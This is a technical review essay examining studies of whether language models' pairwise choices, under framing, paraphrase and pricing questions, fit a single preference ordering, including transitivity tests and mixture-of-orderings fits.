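Averaged over six model families, the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by 21.3 percentage points for value-tinted narration, by 8.6 points for temporal slices, and by about zero for vividness. Without the baseline, a reader might have attributed all of the vividness flips to framing.

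The baseline is high, with between 11% and 23% of decisions reversing after a paraphrase, but some of these reversals may be due to sampling. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing one option, two batches of ten answers to the same prompt will have different majorities about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. Repeating the original prompt would show how much of the baseline is due to sampling.

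The comparison is also uneven because Hwang and colleagues always directed the framing against the model's original choice, for example by emphasising a value that supported the other option or by making that option more vivid. If a paraphrase pushes the choice either way equally often, only half of its pushes can cause a flip. A framing that moves choices no further than a paraphrase does, but always against the original choice, could therefore produce up to twice as many flips. Value-tinted narration produces 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, so the flip rates do not establish that it moves choices much further than a paraphrase does. They do show that it moves choices in a predictable direction, which matters more here because sampling noise has no predictable direction.

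The framings may not always preserve the facts. A language model rated value-tinted narration 4.4 out of 5 on average for doing so, and human raters gave similar scores. But one example with a perfect quality score changes the argument. In the original, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster. In the new version, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". This rules out alternatives that the original left open, so a model with a single fixed ordering could reasonably change its answer.

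### One rewording that reverses the majority

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect of a rewording. Wang and Zhang gave a voting game to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times in each of two wordings. Everyone who votes for A survives, while those who vote for B survive only if at least half of all voters choose B. In the first wording, models read that A guarantees survival and that B means death if too few people choose it. In the second, they read that B voters die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most choose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second. By the calculation in the kayak example, the wording accounts for about 45% of the variance in the pooled answers.

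The families differed widely. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models chose it between 25% and 35% of the time.

Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, which they are except in an exact tie. But the second wording leaves models to infer that A voters survive, and some may not have done so. In this game, a good choice also depends on what other voters will do. A wording that highlights the outcome in which everyone survives may lead a model to expect more votes for B, which could change its own vote without changing how it ranks the outcomes.

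The low temperature of 0.1 probably also enlarged the effect. For a model that answers immediately with one letter, a rise from 40% to 60% at temperature 1 would become a rise from 2% to 98% at 0.1. The direction of the shift is hard to attribute to chance, but its size is a poor measure of how strongly the wording affects the underlying probabilities. The study also used only one game, so we can't tell from it whether the second wording would favour cooperation elsewhere.

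### Whether a wording's effect recurs

The study by Blumer and colleagues tests the same 50 wordings of a question on names, numbers and cities. A language model produced the wordings by paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?" In each domain, the researchers paired every item with two others, which gave about 200 pairs. They asked about each pair in both orders with all 50 wordings, making about 20,000 comparisons per model and domain.

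The researchers first tested whether the wordings differ by more than chance. For each wording, they computed how often an item with a certain feature won, such as the larger number or the more popular baby name of 2020. These rates would vary somewhat even if all wordings were equivalent, but Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of values, showed that they varied more than sampling would explain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this held for all 21 combinations of feature and domain in the main analysis (p < 0.001).

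The result varies more across models. Of the 14 combinations of model and domain in the appendix, nine reached p < 0.001, three were significant at weaker levels, and two were not significant. Those two were Gemini 3 Flash on numbers (p = 0.62) and on names (p = 0.08). For some combinations, then, the differences between paraphrases may be only sampling noise.

Blumer and colleagues also split the variance, much as in the kayak example but with an additional part for differences between pairs. Wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance and the pair for 3% to 42%. They label the remaining 51% to 92% noise, but it is only an upper limit on sampling noise. Their statistical model has one term for the wording and one for the pair, so if a wording favours an item in one pair and has the opposite effect in another, the difference ends up in the remainder. A change of ordering could produce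 exactly this pattern. Because the researchers asked each exact question only once, their data cannot separate such effects from sampling noise.

Blumer and colleagues' most useful test is whether a wording has the same effect on other items. Chance variation in the answers about names is independent of chance variation in the answers about cities, so it can't make the same wordings stand out in both. They found that a wording that favoured the first option for names tended to do so for cities too, and that a wording's effect on the tendency to follow alphabetical or numerical order was similarly correlated. They observed such correlations in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Part of the variation between paraphrases is therefore structure that someone who assumed a single ordering would mistake for noise.

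Some of this structure is easy to explain. The most extreme wording asks which item the model "would put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the one that comes first alphabetically or numerically. It is harder to explain why "Please identify your preferred option" was also an occasional outlier, or why commands generally produced more choices of the first option than questions did.

An earlier version of the experiment, which compared every pair, offers some evidence on whether each wording has its own ordering. The researchers estimated the smallest share of comparisons they would have to reverse to make the results fit one ranking. For names, this share was 7% when they took the majority answer across all 50 wordings for each comparison, but between 10% and 28% for individual wordings, excluding one whose answers followed alphabetical order. Pooling made the answers more consistent,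 as it should if the wordings share an ordering and differ mostly by noise. Part of the improvement may come from position effects that cancel out across wordings.

With numbers, by contrast, 17% of the pooled comparisons had to be reversed to fit a single ordering, but only 0.2% of those with the "put first" wording did. That wording produced an almost perfectly consistent ordering, which conflicts with the general tendency to choose the larger number (70% to 79% of comparisons across all wordings). It therefore counts as a context-bound ordering. But the model most likely took the question as a request to sort, so the example is weak evidence about its values.

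The recurrence across domains has the same limitation, since it concerns position and sorting, not what the model favours in the items themselves. A stricter test would split the pairs within one domain in half and check whether the wordings that favour modern names in one half also do so in the other. The researchers would also have to ask each exact question several times, so that they could subtract the sampling noise from the effect of the wordings.

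## Testing whether any single ordering fits

A noise floor measures how much a model's answers vary, but not whether their contradictions fit one ordering. To rule out a single ordering, a test has to show that the contradictions are larger than one noisy ordering would produce. Chawla and colleagues built such a test and applied it to seven open-weight models.

### Comparing every pair of 50 items

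The models compared items in four tasks. In two, which have correct answers, they judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an experiment on what people think a self-driving car should do when a crash is unavoidable. Each is a type of person, such as a male executive, and some descriptions add whether the person is crossing legally.

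Each task has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Chawla and colleagues queried every pair in both orders and under four system prompts, whereas Mazeika and colleagues queried 7% of their pairs. For the jokes, two of the prompts cast the model as a professional comedian and two did not, with slight differences in wording within each style. Random letters labeled the options, and each model ran at its default sampling temperature. The model answered M times in each condition, but Chawla and colleagues do not state M. They discarded answers that named neither letter, so each pair has up to 8 × M answers.

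### The test step by step

The researchers first sort the items by *Borda score*, which is an item's average choice probability against the other 49. Then they take every set of three items, call them A, B and C in descending order of Borda score, and compute by how much the triple falls short of strong stochastic transitivity:

deficit = max( max( p(A,B), p(B,C) ) − p(A,C), 0 ).

If p(A,B) is 0.80 and p(B,C) is 0.70, the strong condition requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.80. The deficit is 0.25 if p(A,C) is 0.55, and zero if p(A,C) is 0.90. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples.

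This average is positive even for a chooser with one ordering, because sampling error pushes some estimated rates below the required level, while errors in the other direction count as zero. For example, if a chooser is indifferent between three items, all three true rates are 0.5. With 20 answers per estimate, the expected deficit is roughly 0.09, even though the chooser's preferences are consistent.

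Chawla and colleagues therefore simulate a chooser with a single ordering. They assume that the choice probability depends only on the gap between two items' Borda scores and never falls as the gap widens. They use *isotonic regression* to find the curve that meets these assumptions and comes closest to the observed rates. If the rates are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.75 for gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it replaces the first two with 0.59. The curve must pass through 0.5 at a gap of zero but can otherwise take any shape that never falls, so they don't have to assume normal or logistic noise. Every such curve satisfies the strong condition, because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the other two.

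Finally, they use the curve to generate 1,000 artificial data sets, each with as many answers per pair as the real one, and compute the average deficit of each. The p-value is the share of these whose average deficit is at least as large as the real data set's. A small p-value means that sampling error around the fitted curve rarely produces contradictions as large as the model's.

### Results for seven models

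The test rejected the null hypothesis of a single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. Chawla and colleagues then repeated it separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and option order, refitting the curve each time. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, and most had p-values of 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 simulations can give.

The table shows the *excess deficit*, the observed deficit minus the average simulated deficit. The researchers report each model's median excess deficit across the eight conditions, and the table lists the smallest and largest of these medians for each task.

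| Task | Smallest excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.0113 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.0577 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Moral Machine | 0.0259 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 0.0924 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| City populations | 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 0.0633 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Half-lives (six models) | 0.0192 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 0.0771 (OLMo 3 7B) |

An excess of 0.05 means that, averaged over all triples, p(A,C) falls short by five percentage points more than sampling error explains. Most values are between one and nine points. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on cities is only 0.02 points but is still significant, so the p-values are a poor measure of effect size.

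In every combination listed, the excess is positive in all eight conditions, so the comedian role, the wording and the order of the options can't account for all of it. If the models have several orderings, something besides these recorded features must at least partly determine which one applies.

The factual tasks also show that an excess can arise without conflicting values. OLMo 3 7B had a larger excess on city populations than on jokes, and judging which city is larger presumably doesn't involve moral or aesthetic values.

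### Which single orderings the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the intransitivity. But a single ordering is guaranteed to satisfy the strong condition only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. The Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance, so the conclusion does not cover it.

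The violations can be large even when there is only one underlying ordering, ABC. Suppose the scores of A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, and only C's score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. Then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are about 1.00, 0.54 and 0.58, and the deficit, p(A,B) minus p(A,C), is 0.42.

There is an intermediate condition that this model can't violate. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires that, when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the *smaller* of those two rates. In the example, 0.58 exceeds 0.54, so the condition holds. It holds for any choice of means and variances. Write d(A,B) for the standard deviation of the difference between the scores of A and B, and z(A,B) for the difference in their means divided by d(A,B), so that p(A,B) = Φ(z(A,B)). The difference in means between A and C is the sum of the other two:

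z(A,C) · d(A,C) = z(A,B) · d(A,B) + z(B,C) · d(B,C).

The right side is at least the smaller z times the sum d(A,B) + d(B,C). Since d(A,C) can't exceed that sum, z(A,C) must be at least the smaller z. The argument works even if the errors of different items are correlated, as long as they are normal. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) includes probit models, such as Thurstone's, in a broader class that satisfies the moderate condition.

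Other kinds of noise guarantee less. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss Efron's dice. One die has four 4s and two 0s, another has only 3s, and a third has two 6s and four 2s. The first beats the second two thirds of the time, the second beats the third just as often, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Each die has a fixed average and rolls independently, so independent noise around fixed scores can even produce a majority cycle if its distribution is lopsided.

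The table shows what each kind of noise permits when p(A,B) is 0.65 and p(B,C) is 0.60.

| Noise in the scores | Condition guaranteed | p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same distribution for every item | strong | at least 0.65 |
| Normal, with a different spread for each item | moderate | at least 0.60 |
| Independent and symmetric, with any shapes | weak | at least 0.50 |
| Independent, with any shapes | none of the three | can be as low as about 0.38 |

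To exclude the Thurstone model with unequal variances, Chawla and colleagues would need violations of moderate or weak transitivity. Their appendix mentions excesses for weak transitivity, but the results table doesn't include them. The table's MST column contains a "multiplicative cycle residual", according to the caption, not a test of moderate stochastic transitivity. The residual presumably compares the product of the three rates around a cycle in one direction with the product in the other. The Bradley-Terry model makes these products equal. This condition is stricter than strong transitivity, so violations of it don't help to exclude the Thurstone model with unequal variances.

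The direct evidence of weak violations is therefore GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. This is one triple chosen from 19,600, and the researchers do not report how many similar cycles they found or how many a single ordering would produce by chance. It would help to compare the number of cycles with a simulated null, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* does.

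There is still a good reason to test the strong condition. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, the work from which Chawla and colleagues adapted their null, split a set of pairwise strengths into a part that follows a ranking and a part that runs in a circle. In their three-item example, the strengths of A over B, A over C and B over C are

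α · (1, 2, 1) + β · (1, −1, 1),

where α is the weight of the ranking and β the weight of the cycle. The strong condition fails once β exceeds half of α, but a majority cycle appears only when β exceeds twice α. A test for majority cycles alone would miss any cyclic part between those limits. The difficulty is that unequal variances can violate the strong condition too.

Some of the reported violations look like the effect of unequal variances. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, 13.8% of the triples that include Denver violate the strong condition, compared with an average of 5.7%. (The appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model and task, so the two figures must be based on different criteria.) Chawla and colleagues attribute the concentration to orderings that disagree about Denver, but a single ordering with a large variance for Denver would also produce it. Fitting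 a Thurstone model with unequal variances to the same answers and simulating data from it would show whether the real answers contain more violations than the fitted model predicts.

### Borda gaps and false alarms

The test can also go wrong when the noise is the same for every item, because the gap between two Borda scores only approximates the gap between the underlying scores. Suppose 48 items have nearly equal scores and two others, A and B, are far better. A beats B 95% of the time, but both almost always beat the other 48, so their Borda scores differ by only about 0.06. Two of the 48 can have the same gap even though one beats the other only 56% of the time. The fitted curve must give both pairs the same probability, so it is wrong about at least one of them, although the data come from a single ordering with equal noise.

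Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for scores close enough together that the curve converting score gaps into probabilities is nearly straight. That condition is doubtful for at least some of their data. In the mixture of orderings they later fit to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, Denver's score varies by about 25 units between orderings. In a Bradley-Terry model, a change of about six units in the score gap raises a choice probability from 5% to 95%.

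If the curve's probabilities are wrong, the simulated answers have the wrong amount of sampling error, because rates near 0.5 fluctuate more than rates near 1. In the example, the simulated answers about A and B would be too noisy, which makes a rejection less likely. Other arrangements of scores could make false rejections more likely. This mismatch in sampling error seems a more plausible explanation for excesses near 0.01 than for those near 0.09.

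Running the whole test many times on data generated from a known single ordering would show how often the test wrongly rejects that ordering. Chawla and colleagues ran 720 fits on artificial data to validate their mixture model but report no such check of the transitivity test.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reports a false-rejection rate close to the intended 5%, even in the least favourable case. The simulations used 2,000 data sets per setting, with 3, 10 or 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair. In the same case, an older procedure's false-rejection rate was well above 5% and grew with the number of comparisons. That procedure assumes that no pair is exactly tied, but the simulated data contained ties, so more data made it less reliable.

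Toyoda's test can also provide evidence for weak transitivity, which the test by Chawla and colleagues can't. Their null hypothesis is transitivity, and failing to reject it isn't evidence that it holds. Toyoda's null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it supports weak transitivity. Suppose the observed rates for three items are p(A,B) = 0.65, p(B,C) = 0.60 and p(A,C) = 0.58. With 100 answers per pair, the test statistic is 2.6, below the critical value of 4.23, so the data don't establish that A beats C. With 200 answers per pair and the same rates, the statistic is 5.1, which is enough to establish it. For a longer list, the result depends on the triple with the smallest statistic, so three nearly tied items can prevent the test from confirming weak transitivity for a list of 50. Confirming a ranking this way would therefore take many answers per pair, even for a model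 that has one.

### Option letters

The letters that label the options may also contribute to the excess. Chawla and colleagues describe the letters as random, but their printed algorithm draws two letters once for each pair, before it loops over prompts and orders. If it draws Q for the athlete and C for the executive, those letters stay with them in all 8M answers about that pair. A model that tends to answer "C" will then favour the executive, and swapping the order of the options won't cancel the effect.

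Suppose a model is indifferent between all the items, but the letters shift each pair's choice rate by ten percentage points in a random direction. With enough answers to make sampling error negligible, p(A,C) is 0.4 half the time, and in three quarters of those cases at least one of the other two rates is 0.6. The average deficit is therefore 3/8 × 0.2 = 0.075, within the range the researchers report. A quarter of the triples are also majority cycles, so finding weak violations would not rule out this explanation. Real items are not all tied, and the effect would be smaller for pairs with a clear winner.

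The tests within fixed prompts and orders do not help, because each pair has the same letters in all eight conditions. Chawla and colleagues mention that one could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they focus on prompt and order. The program they ran may differ from the printed version, since the accompanying text describes sampling letters "at inference time". If the two match, drawing new letters for every query would remove the problem.

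The simulation draws each answer independently at random, so any deviation that recurs whenever the model is given a particular pair counts against a single ordering. Several orderings would produce recurring deviations, but so would a mistaken belief about two cities or a criterion that the model applies to only some pairs. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, the excess deficit is 0.0329, yet the mixture fitted to the same data uses only one ordering.

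### When models name a price

A numerical answer gives more information than a choice between options, and a model's numbers must be consistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt describes a customer's preferences in a sentence or two, such as a wish for a cheap flight. One type of question asks for the highest price the customer would pay for an item. The other gives two items and their listed prices, and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

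Suppose a model says the customer would pay at most $200 for room X, listed at $150, and $260 for room Y, listed at $230. X is then worth $50 more than it costs and Y $30 more, so Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X. If the model also says that Y could cost $10 more and still match X, its two estimates differ by $30 and favour different rooms.

The researchers give every item a single dollar value, choosing the values that best fit the average answers to both types of question. They measure the overall misfit by the root mean squared error, a typical distance in dollars between the averages and the fit. To test whether random variation explains this error, they generate 2,000 artificial data sets that agree with the fitted values but keep each question's observed scatter. They also make two local comparisons, checking the direct answer about two offers first against the sum of two answers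 that pass through an intermediate offer, and then against the difference between the two separately stated prices, as in the hotel example.

Six models answered 300 questions 15 times each. There are nine groups, one for each customer description, and the table gives the number for which the overall test rejected a single set of values. The percentages are the shares of local comparisons that differed by more than sampling error at the 95% level. The last column gives the share in which the separate prices and the direct answer clearly favoured opposite offers.

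| Model | Groups rejected | Direct answer against two steps | Direct answer against separate prices | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

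Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest average fitting errors of the six models for flights and hotels. It probably looks the most consistent in the table because its answers varied so widely that 15 repetitions were too few to separate recurring disagreement from noise. Across models, the average error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so some described implausible offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000.

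Most of these inconsistencies are compatible with a single ordering. Suppose three offers are worth $0, $50 and $100 to the customer, and a model understates large differences, estimating a $50 difference as $40 and a $100 difference as $60. Its estimates for the two $50 differences add up to $80, while its estimate for the full $100 difference is $60, but all three estimates rank the offers in the same order. Ford and colleagues also point out that a consistent ranking does not imply consistent dollar amounts.

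Only the reversals in the last column are direct evidence about the ordering, and each model shows one to six of them in 48 comparisons. They are unlikely to be due to chance, because even if two offers were worth the same, the two estimates would clearly favour opposite offers only about once in 800 comparisons.

In every model, answers to the two types of question disagreed with each other more often than the direct and two-step answers did. Because the type of question is an observable feature of the prompt, this is some evidence that context affects the values a model expresses. However, a separate set of values for each type of question would not remove all the inconsistency. The two-step comparison uses only questions about pairs of offers, and in five of the six models it failed far more often than the 5% expected by chance. Also, only the questions about pairs mention listed prices.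 A model might treat a high price as a sign of quality and so change its estimate of what the item is worth without changing its understanding of the customer's preferences.

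## Fitting several hidden orderings

A failed transitivity test does not show why a language model's choices contradict each other. Chawla and colleagues think that several orderings produce the contradictions. They estimate each ordering, and the share of choices it determines, from the model's answers.

### Scores, weights and coin flips

In their statistical model, each hidden ordering is a *component*, which has a score for every item. For each answer, chance first selects a component, and the probability of selecting it is its *weight*. The answer then comes either from a fair coin flip or from the component's scores, by the Bradley-Terry rule. Component k picks item i over item j with probability

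p_k(i,j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_k(i) − θ_k(j)),

where α_k is the share of coin flips, θ_k(i) is the score of item i, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The overall choice probability is the average over the components, weighted by π_1, π_2 and so on:

p(i,j) = π_1 · p_1(i,j) + π_2 · p_2(i,j) + …

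Suppose the car must hit either an executive or a child. A higher score here means the model is more likely to sacrifice that person. The first component has a weight of 0.7, and 10% of its answers are coin flips. The executive scores 2 points more than the child, so this component sacrifices the executive with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.84. The second component has a weight of 0.3, and 20% of its answers are coin flips. The executive scores 1 point less than the child, so the probability is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.32. Overall, the model sacrifices the executive with probability 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.68.

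A single ordering with a score gap of 0.77 would also give a rate of 0.68, so one pair provides no evidence about the number of orderings. That evidence has to come from how the rates of many pairs relate to each other.

The coin flip comes from *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023), which models contests that mix luck with skill. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a vastly better player practically always wins. If a coin flip decides 20% of games, that player still loses one game in ten. Chawla and colleagues added the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say they are picking at random.

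Position bias also raises α, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each option half the time once both presentation orders are pooled, just as it would if it chose at random. A large α therefore doesn't prove that the model's choices are random.

### Recovering orderings from choice rates

With 50 items and five components, the statistical model has 254 free parameters, fitted to 1,225 choice rates. Having more rates than parameters doesn't guarantee that only one set of orderings fits the data. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that only one set fits when there are two Bradley-Terry components and at least five items, apart from special cases that have zero probability of arising by chance. (Four items would give only six rates for seven unknowns.) But the proof assumes the rates are known exactly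 and doesn't cover coin flips or more than two components, so Chawla and colleagues have to rely on simulations for their larger model.

Fitting several orderings would be easier if an analyst knew that certain answers came from the same component. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier methods use groups of comparisons made by one person, which carry more information than isolated comparisons. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) similarly finds that observing choices on several occasions makes it easier to infer hidden types of chooser from aggregate data. Chawla and colleagues ask every question separately, and their statistical model draws a component at random for each answer. If an ordering persisted through a conversation, researchers could ask several questions in one conversation and look for answers that shift together.

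### Limiting and counting the components

Adding components can always fit the observed rates at least as well, so the fit needs some limit on their number. Chawla and colleagues use a *Dirichlet process prior*, a starting assumption about how the weights are distributed. The first component takes a random fraction of the total weight, the second takes a random fraction of what is left, and so on, up to five components in these fits. A parameter γ controls how large these fractions tend to be. When γ is 0.5, the first component gets about 67% of the weight on average and the second 22%. When γ is 0.1, they get 91% and 8%. An additional component therefore gains much weight only if it improves the fit enough to overcome this assumption. Chawla and colleagues try both values in their simulations but do not say which one they use for the language models.

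This kind of prior doesn't reliably recover the true number of components. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that when a version with no maximum number of components is fitted to data from a single bell curve, the estimated probability that there is just one cluster falls to zero as the data grow. Other researchers had already noticed that such fits tend to have too many components, and that ignoring tiny clusters reduces the problem.

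The *effective component count* does something similar, because small components add little to it. It is

k_eff = exp( −Σ π_k · ln π_k ).

Two components with equal weights give a count of 2, while weights of 95% and 5% give 1.22. The formula uses only the weights, so a high count does not mean that the orderings disagree much. Two nearly identical orderings with equal weights would also give 2.

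### Tests on artificial data

Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure by generating answers from known components and trying to recover those components. They varied the number of components, the correlation between the components' scores and the share of coin flips, and repeated each combination three times.

With one component, recovery was almost perfect. In an example with five, the estimated scores still correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, but the typical error rose from 0.01 to 0.31 points. Most of the error was in the components with the smallest weights, and the fit underestimated the share of coin flips. Recovery failed when many components had highly correlated scores. It also failed when coin flips dominated, regardless of the number of components. Highly correlated scores are likely in practice, since two moral outlooks can conflict on some dilemmas and still agree on most.

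Chawla and colleagues conclude that their procedure recovers up to four components faithfully and does worse with five. They describe simulations with only one, two, three and five components, so the claim about four is an interpolation. They also generated the artificial data from the same statistical model they then fitted, so the simulations show that the procedure can find a mixture when there is one, but not what it finds when the answers arise in some other way.

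### How many orderings the fits use

The table gives the effective component count for each language model and task. An asterisk marks fits that failed at least one of the researchers' convergence checks. The fitting program explores parameter values at random, and a failed check means it may not have explored them thoroughly enough to give a trustworthy result.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
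|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Nine of the 28 fits use essentially one ordering, and the other 19 have counts of at least 1.64. Neither the model nor the type of task predicts the count well. Gemma 4 31B needs one ordering for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Gemma 3 12B needs about two for the dilemmas and one for jokes. Chawla and colleagues note that dividing the tasks into moral and aesthetic ones does not explain the pattern.

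The highest counts are the least certain. Four fits gave counts above 4, in or near the range where the simulations recovered the scores less well. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are also close to the maximum of five, so they might have been higher if more components had been allowed. The 95% credible intervals are very narrow (4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine), but they depend on the mixture being the right description and on the program having explored all the plausible solutions.

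The counts also have little relation to the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that motivated the mixture. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess deficit on half-lives, yet its fit there uses a single ordering, while GPT-OSS 20B had the smallest on the Moral Machine and has a count of 3.86. Some mismatch is expected, because several orderings can combine without violating transitivity. But a single Bradley-Terry ordering with coin flips always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so OLMo 3 7B's fit doesn't explain its contradictions about half-lives.

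### Human respondents and the two Gemma models

Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human answers from the original Moral Machine experiment, using dilemmas with one person on each side. The effective count is 2.57, from three components:

- The largest, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues call it *vulnerability-protective*.
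- A *status-protective* component, with 26%, spares people who cross legally and have a high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
- The remaining 15% belongs to a component without a clear interpretation.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the vulnerability-protective one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two orderings with this correlation still disagree on about a quarter of all pairs. Gemma 3 12B matches neither of the two interpretable human orderings. One of its components ranks a pregnant woman as someone to spare but a child in a stroller as someone to sacrifice, and both components place the executive near the middle. It has only two components, but they differ from each other more than the human respondents' components do. The aggregate rankings of the two Gemma models are almost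 unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

Chawla and colleagues link this difference to model size. They cite Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 75 model configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas and measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and social status, influenced each model's choices. Takemoto compared these influences with the human averages and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from the human pattern by about 21%. By the same formula, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters would reduce it by only 9%, so size alone is unlikely to explain why one Gemma model resembles the main human ordering and the other doesn't. The models also differ in generation and training.

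The human components need not exist within any one person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a Moral Machine data set with 1.3 million voters, who judged 13 dilemmas per session. A weight of 26% could mean that about a quarter of these people protect status, or that everyone does so about a quarter of the time. Choices made within one session could distinguish these possibilities, but the mixture is fitted only to the totals for each pair. A language model's answers all come from one network, so its components cannot be different respondents in the ordinary sense.

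### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A mixture with 254 free parameters could fit the observed rates better than a single ordering just because it is more flexible. Chawla and colleagues therefore test it on pairs whose answers were all left out of the fit. They divide the pairs at random into five groups, fit the mixture to four and predict the choices in the fifth, then repeat this until each group has served as the test. Each item in a test pair still appears in about 39 other pairs, which they can use to estimate the item's scores.

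The comparison uses the mean squared error of predictions from three models: an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a Bradley-Terry model with coin flips, and the mixture with up to five components. The second model shows whether an improvement comes from the coin flips alone.

For most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicts at least as well as both alternatives. The gains are largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. All versions without a mixture assume the same noise for every item, so the comparison does not show how a single ordering with unequal variances would perform.

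The gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives are the best evidence for the mixture, because an analyst predicting new pairs can't choose which ordering applied after seeing the answers. But the test pairs use the same items and prompts as the pairs used to fit the mixture, so the gains do not show that the orderings carry over to new dilemmas or other tasks.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak results on jokes and populations to "near-unimodal" fits, in which one component has almost all the weight, but their own counts contradict this. Averaged over the seven models, the effective count is 2.8 for the Moral Machine, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for populations and 2.0 for jokes. The mixture improves predictions much more for half-lives than for populations, even though their average counts are nearly the same, so a count well above 1 doesn't guarantee that the additional orderings predict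 anything.

Many components can bring little predictive gain for several reasons. The extra components may reflect accidental patterns in the pairs used for fitting. Or a single ordering may already predict most pairs so well that little is left to improve. The components may also be real but disagree about only a few items. If two orderings of cities differed only in the position of Denver, they would make different predictions for 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%. Reducing the squared error on those pairs by 0.05 would reduce the overall average by 0.002. To check for this, researchers would have to report the gains for the disputed items separately.

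### Cities, isotopes and patchy knowledge

High counts also occur on the factual tasks. OLMo 3 7B's answers about cities have a count of 4.86, close to the count for five equally weighted components, but it would make little sense to interpret these components as five systems of values.

DeepSeek-R1 14B's components disagree about Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank it third, nearly level with New York, while the component with the largest weight ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B's components disagree about Louisville in a similar way. Chawla and colleagues call this *structured confusion* because the errors concentrate on particular cities instead of affecting all of them equally.

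Several orderings could arise if a model uses its knowledge for some comparisons and shortcuts for others. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that language models comparing two entities often ignore their own numerical knowledge and instead follow the entities' popularity, their order in the prompt, or the words that tend to occur near their names. If a model judged some pairs of cities by estimated population and others by fame, the fit could find two coherent orderings, one from large to small and the other from famous to obscure. Chawla and colleagues did not test whether any of their components follow popularity.

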